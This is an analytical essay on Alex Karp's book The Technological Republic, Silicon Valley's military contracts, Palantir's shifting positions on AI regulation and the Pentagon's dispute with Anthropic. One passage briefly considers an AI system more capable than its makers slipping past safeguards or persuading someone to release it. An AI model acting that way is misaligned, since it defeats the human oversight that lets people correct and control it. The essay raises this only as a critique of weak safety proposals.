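The Post article admits that humanity's handling of nuclear weapons was "dozens of times nearly catastrophic", which matters more than the statistics. If there were 24 such incidents and each had a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 62%. The 2% is invented, but the example shows that a policy can have more than a one in three chance of ending in disaster and still produce a peaceful record. Anyone who wants to repeat the policy with AI needs evidence other than our survival that the danger was small.

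### What do engineers owe?

The debt argument has a sound historical basis. Karp and Zamiska show that military money paid for much of early Silicon Valley, and even a scathing review in The New Republic accepts this as broadly true. But the review calls it question-begging to conclude that Silicon Valley, having benefited from the state, has a duty to make the state's armed forces more lethal.

The book contains a good reason to doubt that step. Karp and Zamiska quote a November 1944 letter in which Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, how the country could use the lessons of wartime science in peacetime, for purposes such as public health. An engineer who accepts the debt could therefore settle it by working on vaccines, or by paying taxes. Karp and Zamiska also complain that Silicon Valley has neglected medicine and education, but their "affirmative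 obligation" is to take part in the nation's defence.

Their second argument does single out defence. Engineers who refuse military work live under the protection of American forces and, they write, bear "none of its costs". This complaint about free riding is more persuasive, but it applies equally to people in other professions. To single out engineers, Karp would have to add that they have a skill the army badly needs and cannot easily find elsewhere.

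Neither argument explains when an engineer may refuse to build weapons. If gratitude were enough, Chinese engineers would have the same duty to Beijing. Karp and Zamiska avoid this conclusion by basing the duty on the West's protection of individual rights. But then the duty depends on whether the government still protects those rights and what it wants the weapons for. Dessauer asks when refusing to cooperate with the government is an act of patriotism, and observes that Karp and Zamiska leave the question open.

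### From refusal to contracts

Karp had real examples of refusal when he wrote the essay, the best known being Google's departure from Project Maven. Quillette's *Deprograming Patriotism*, drawing on an article by Peter Thiel, adds that Google had recently opened an AI laboratory in Beijing without any comparable protest, which makes the episode look worse. But Microsoft went ahead with a contract for soldiers' headsets despite its employees' objections.

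The companies had largely changed sides by the time the book appeared, on 18 February 2025, and more contracts followed a few months later:

- **January 2024:** OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons.
- **November 2024:** Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir.
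- **December 2024:** OpenAI agreed to work on defences against drones with the weapons company Anduril.
- **4 February 2025:** Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.
- **Mid-2025:** the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Karp and Zamiska acknowledge OpenAI's change of course, then turn to the protesters who gathered outside its office. They still write of an "entire generation" of engineers that has turned its back on the state. That may still be true of some staff, since a company can sign a contract that its engineers dislike. The New Republic attributes workers' silence partly to fear after layoffs and firings. The contracts are therefore poor evidence that engineers were persuaded, as Karp wanted them to be.

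The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 did not fit Karp's complaint either. Anthropic was already supplying the military and objected to two uses, autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. UnHerd (2026) argued that Karp had in many ways got his new Manhattan Project but had never specified what voluntary cooperation would require. The Pentagon's answer, it said, was that "cooperation need not be voluntary". Scientists on the original Manhattan Project had more freedom. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that there would be no German bomb.

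### Reviews and the 22 points

Admirers of the book tend to like its diagnosis. Quillette's reviewer found a "compelling case" that the software industry should renew its commitment to the nation, and thought the argument was more interesting because it came from a Democratic donor who attacks "market triumphalism". Hostile reviewers on the left suspected a commercial purpose. A writer in the London Review of Books said the book "effectively serves as a sales brochure", and John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, called it a proposal for "a kind of tech oligarchy".

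The more damaging criticism comes from people who share some of his aims. Tanner Greer, who also wants a patriotic technological elite, agrees with the complaint about engineers but finds "no roadmap" for changing them. In American Affairs' *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, he argues that the industrialists who governed America after the Civil War became patriots through shared experience rather than exhortation. The war brought them together with politicians and officers, and they went on to build shared schools, clubs and a political coalition. In The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, he adds that Karp and Zamiska demand a return to national values without saying what those values are.

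Barthold (2025), in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, thinks Karp and Zamiska take liberalism for granted. They call the commitment to it "uncontroversial" and look for something grander. Ten days after their book was published, Donald Trump and his vice-president berated Ukraine's president in the Oval Office, and Barthold doubted that the West they wanted to arm still existed in the form they assumed. This is a serious problem for their argument, because they justify powerful weapons by the character of the society that holds them, but control of those weapons passes to whoever wins the next election.

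In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X, where they drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir repeated that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt" and extended the idea of service to everyone by raising the possibility of bringing back the military draft. One blogger, in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, called the points "pro-fascist" and noted that rearming Germany and Japan, which they also recommend, would be good for Palantir's business. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore read them as an attempt to write a legal and economic doctrine for a pact between private companies and the state, and asked who would be accountable for the results.

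Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, considered Greer's critique more insightful than the charges of fascism, but preferred a different model, the American leaders of 1940 to 1970. In his account, they succeeded because they put the national good above their class interests and opened their ranks to outsiders. By that standard, Karp's engineers would have to do much more for the country than build weapons.

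## Risk, regulation and Palantir's interests

Karp wants the United States to build military AI fast, but in 2023 he also called for guardrails, standards and human oversight, in which people supervise what an AI system does and take responsibility for it. Since then he has talked less about the dangers of AI and more about its politics and business.

### Guardrails and standards in 2023

In April 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the uses of AI it classes as riskiest. Karp told Wright that he preferred American and British law, which in his view protected data without too much regulation. He thought the EU's rules would make it harder for networks to exchange messages, and so to check and repeat an algorithm's analysis. The draft exempted systems built only for military use, so his complaint concerned Palantir's civilian customers more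 than its weapons work.

Karp conceded that nobody could find out how a language model had reached a result, but said a customer could still judge whether the result was "legitimate and valuable". This is harder with a proposed target than with a sales forecast. The customer can compare a forecast with next month's sales, but an officer may discover a targeting mistake only after the strike.

Karp also dismissed companies that claim nobody can abuse their technology. He called Palantir's products "crazy hard" to abuse because of their audit logs. The logs may deter a rogue employee, but because the customer holds them, they offer little protection if the customer's leaders order the abuse.

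Karp made his most specific safety proposal in the Times essay that July, calling for "moats and guardrails" to limit how far AI programs could "autonomously integrate with other systems", such as power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. This is sensible, since a model with no access to a grid's controls cannot easily shut the grid down. But AIP exists to connect language models to its customers' operations, including military ones. The proposal is compatible with AIP because it would limit only autonomous integration, and AIP's customers can require a person's approval. Karp was therefore asking for the kind of protections Palantir already sold, though they may still be good ones.

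In September 2023 Palantir signed the voluntary White House commitments on AI safety that seven other companies had made in July. Karp went further in his Senate statement that December, warning that without proper laws and standards, AI's "inherent dangers" might outweigh its greatest benefits. He accepted that general rules might be necessary, but he thought each sector also needed its own, and he wanted the people closest to each industry to have the means to write them. Those people know things that a general regulator does not, but they also include the companies that would have to obey the rules. Karp wanted academics and civil society to take part as well.

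On defence, Karp told the senators that AI should "empower, not replace" human decision-making as far as possible, and that the country had to reaffirm the need for human oversight. He did not say what oversight requires, such as whether an officer must have a minimum time to review each target, or whether a drone must hold its fire if it loses contact with its operator. Without such details, a planner who approves a strike every fourteen seconds could count as providing human oversight.

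### "Absorb a lot of risk"

By 2025 Karp was warning about jobs. *AI could unleash ‘deep societal upheavals’ that many elites are ignoring* (Ma, 2025) reports his view that AI could be good for the workforce overall, but only "if we work very, very hard at it". According to OODA Loop, Karp told CNBC the same month that his "general bias on AI is it is dangerous".

That November Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news site Axios, asked Karp to "go dark" and describe what could go wrong with AI. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* quotes his answer at length. Karp said AI could go wrong "in lots of ways", but "we need to absorb a lot of risk there", because it would "go right and wrong" either for the United States or for China. When Allen asked again, this time about the effect on people, Karp replied that the risk to absorb was "going long on this",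 an investor's phrase for betting that something will rise in value. He said one of the two countries would be dominant, and the rules would depend on which. He saw "huge dangers" in surveillance but thought Americans would have "far fewer rights" if their country was not in the lead.

Gizmodo's headline overstates Karp's position. He said that Chinese dominance would be worse for Americans' rights, not that he accepted a surveillance state. But he set no limit on the risk he wanted the country to take, and he did not repeat his 2023 warning that, without proper standards, the dangers could outweigh the benefits. The setting may explain some of the difference, since he prepared the Senate statement in writing but answered Allen off the cuff.

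Karp named "social instability" as the gravest risk. His example was populist movements that want the government to run grocery stores, an idea associated with Zohran Mamdani, who had just won New York's mayoral election. Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025) reports that he also thought AI could lead to dysfunction and even violence if workers at all levels do not share in the gains. He expected people with vocational training to do well and Yale graduates with only general knowledge to struggle. In September 2026 he told CNBC that "you can't have a revolution where I become 50 times wealthier" while everyone else gains 10%, though Novak adds that he opposed a wealth tax.

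In principle, a country can absorb risks like these by retraining workers, repealing a surveillance law or voting out the government that passed it. Losing control of an AI system more capable than its makers is different because there might be no second attempt, and people in every other country would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Such a loss of control would "go wrong for us" and for China.

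Karp's essay raises this danger by citing the Time magazine warning, but hardly answers it. His moats would help against a system of modest abilities, but a more capable one might find a flaw in them or persuade someone to let it through. He also wants people and algorithms to work together more closely, "to ensure that the machine remains subordinate to its creator", but he does not explain how this would restrain a system more capable than its operators. He writes that we must not avoid building "sharp tools for fear they may be turned against us", but an enemy who turns a tool against its owner is misusing it, whereas the Time article described a loss of control. Karp does understand irreversible harm. He told Allen that technology billionaires have bunkers because people in the industry notice a 25% chance of "non-recoverable death" where a political campaign sees a 25% chance of losing.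 Applied to AI, that thinking is a reason to ask how large the risk is before accepting it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, seeking the right to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The dispute set Palantir's customer against its supplier. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]," Karp told Mathews in March. Emil Michael of the Pentagon alleged that Palantir had reported Anthropic for asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

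Karp was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and he wanted Silicon Valley to form a consortium and "self-impose" them. But he supported "wide license" for the Pentagon, which he said was dealing with people trying to kill American soldiers. He also said there had never been any sense that the military would use these products domestically. If that is right, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance without changing its plans, and its objection was to letting a supplier set any limits.

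The limit on autonomous weapons is harder for Karp to argue against, because Anthropic was asking for a form of the human oversight that he had urged on the Senate in 2023. He could reasonably say that oversight is the job of officers and elected officials, not of a software company. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would also object to Anthropic's executives deciding how the country fights. But "wide license" leaves the military to decide how much oversight it needs, and Karp did not say what should happen if it decides on very little.

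Palantir also has business that tests Karp's sympathy for limits at home. It works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, and Mathews reports growing criticism from Palantir's own employees as ICE carried out aggressive operations in cities such as Minneapolis. Palantir has long had a privacy and civil liberties team and an ethics hotline. It could also adopt the limits Karp favours without waiting for a consortium. When Allen raised the fear of a surveillance state, Karp pointed to companies instead, saying they do "98%" of the monitoring of Americans, often to sell them things like cornflakes, according to Axios (2025).

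Karp had already given the labs a blunter warning at a conference in early March. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* that Karp said the government would nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar job and also "screw[ed] the military". He used a slur for anyone who could not see this coming. He expected left and right to agree on the issue, since AI companies would have given both sides a reason to dislike them.

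Karp's warning had some basis. Gizmodo reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had threatened to force Anthropic to build what the military wanted by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. But the warning is only a prediction about the government's power. It gives a lab a reason to comply, but no reason to think the government's demands are right. The warning also suited Palantir, which, as Gioino points out, stood to lose one of its best models if Anthropic refused.

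Karp went further in June, predicting that within two years Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half the stock of large AI companies into public ownership would look moderate, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). He said he had spent six months privately warning AI executives that people who wanted to nationalise their companies had the momentum. Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts* (2026) reports that he complained the same week that executives who boasted about AI layoffs were helping Sanders's cause. By September he was telling CNBC that the labs themselves wanted nationalisation, as protection from lawsuits, but he did not explain why he had then needed to warn them about it.

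### The quarrel with the labs

On 1 July 2026 CNBC's hosts asked Karp about a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia, but he talked about the frontier labs instead for some twenty minutes. Most of his complaints were commercial. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*, Farrell (2026) quotes him as saying that businesses were "livid" at paying for tokens, the units of text labs charge for, "that create no value". He called the prices a "wealth tax" and said that customers were also handing over their data. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) found companies switching to cheaper Chinese models, which supports his complaint about price but does not show that the American models were worthless. Karp himself called Anthropic's growth unlike anything he had seen.

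Karp also asked whether the country was really going to "outsource the battlefield" to the consensus view in Silicon Valley. The question is about who should control military AI, and it continues his argument from the Anthropic dispute.

Only one complaint concerned safety, and it ran counter to his 2023 warnings. He said the labs had "irresponsibly" oversold their models as dangerous to everyone and used this as an excuse to withhold them from the Pentagon while giving them to America's adversaries. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, though Chinese labs have trained on their outputs. Karp may have been right that some warnings also serve as advertising, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, and he offered no test of that.

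He was calmer on 27 July. "We are going to end up having to regulate AI, there's no doubt," he said in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path* (2026). He rejected both having no regulation and the European kind, which he accused of keeping out "companies like Palantir". He wanted rules written by people who understood the technology, "in a way where we win". He did not say what those rules would be, and was vaguer about this than in 2023.

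Palantir had by then urged the Trump administration not to ban open-weight models. Karp said they suited his customers and sometimes outperformed the frontier labs' models. Open-weight models also raise a safety problem, because developers cannot recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. Adversaries can download American models too, which could erode the lead Karp fears giving up. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American ban would not take those away from China.

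Open-weight models also make Palantir less dependent on the labs. Axios notes that Palantir increasingly competes with them to be the platform through which businesses and governments use AI. In November Karp told investors that "Sovereign AI", meaning AI that governments and other customers run under their own control, was "purpose-built for Palantir". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026) quotes him describing AIP with "fine-tuned open-weight models" as part of the offer. This pitch closely followed his public criticism of the labs in July. Palantir's revenue that quarter had risen 96% to $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*).

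### Interest or conviction?

| Date | Karp on risk and rules | Palantir's business around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | No pause; American and British law better than the EU's plan | AIP announced two weeks earlier |
| July 2023 | "Moats and guardrails" around AI's access to infrastructure | AIP with its first customers |
| December 2023 | Rules by sector, human oversight, mandates to buy commercial software | TITAN award three months later, Maven contract five months later |
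| November 2025 | The United States must "absorb a lot of risk" | Army agreement worth up to $10 billion earlier that year |
| March 2026 | "Wide license" for the military, limits at home | Maven made a program of record the same week |
| July 2026 | Regulation will come; no ban on open-weight models | Pentagon memo on buying Palantir software without competition in August |

Karp asked for more restraint in 2023 than he has since, and Palantir's government business has grown over the same period. This is consistent with a financial motive. But Chinese models also improved, policymakers in Washington lost interest in the kind of standards the Senate was discussing in 2023, and the United States went to war with Iran. Any of these changes could have made Karp more hawkish even if money played no part.

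The best evidence of commercial interest is in Karp's Senate statement. Under American law, the Pentagon already had to prefer commercial products where practicable, and Palantir had used that law to win a case against the Army in 2016. Karp wanted Congress to go further and require the Pentagon to buy from a commercial provider whenever AI software was the core of a purchase and a commercial product was available. He also suggested requiring it to buy software from companies whose main expertise is software, which would favour Palantir over traditional weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin.

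Karp argued that software firms work faster and that the Pentagon wastes billions repeating research that private investors have already paid for. Palantir's own early struggles with Pentagon buyers suggest he had a point. Yet the obligation, as he worded it, applies whenever a commercial product is available, even if the government could build a better or cheaper one. Another proposal would let start-ups gain security approval through established companies' existing authorisations. This would help potential competitors, but also Palantir, which sells such a service, called FedStart. Karp did not tell the senators that his company would benefit from these changes, though this was almost certainly obvious to them.

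Karp held the core of his view before AIP and Palantir's largest contracts, which is some evidence of conviction. Gordon (2023) reports that in January 2023 he told an audience at Davos that Palantir wanted people "on the side of the West" and that anyone who disagreed should not work there. But he already had an interest in military spending by then, because Palantir had sold software to intelligence agencies almost from the start and earned more than half its revenue from governments.

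Karp also deserves some credit for disclosing in the Times essay that Palantir "has a stake in this debate". But he then called the interests of the company and the country "fundamentally aligned", which in effect tells readers not to worry about a conflict. Palantir's refusal to do business in Russia and China looks costlier, since it may have meant giving up substantial revenue. But Palantir could not have expected to keep the CIA as a customer if it had sold its software to Beijing.

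None of this settles whether Karp is sincere, because a sincere Karp and a self-interested one would have said nearly the same things. If someone gives the two even odds, and thinks a sincere Karp would oppose a pause with 90% probability and a self-interested one with 95%, hearing him oppose it should lower the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%. If Karp instead backed a rule that would cost Palantir a major contract, and a sincere Karp would do this with 30% probability and a self-interested one with 5%, the chance of sincerity would rise from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. The numbers are invented, but any others that are close together in the first case and far apart in the second would give a similar result.

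Both explanations can be true. Karp helped build a company around his beliefs, and that company then made him rich. In that case, the useful question is what he would do if his beliefs conflicted with his financial interests.

Karp's public record offers a few weak tests of whether his views simply follow Palantir's interests. Calling AI dangerous and warning about lost jobs is awkward for someone who sells it, though calling it dangerous also makes it sound powerful. He risked Palantir's access to Claude by siding with the Pentagon over Anthropic, but the alternative would have endangered the company's largest contracts.

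Palantir's work for ICE is a better test, since Karp says he wants limits on domestic uses of AI and Palantir could refuse work that breaches them. Human oversight is another, because he could support a binding minimum review time for each target even if it made Maven slower and less attractive to buyers. His response to a verifiable agreement with China, Russia and Iran would also be revealing, since he has said he would then accept heavy legal limits. Emails or board minutes from before 2023 might be better evidence than any interview, particularly if they showed Karp turning down profitable work for the reasons he now gives in public.
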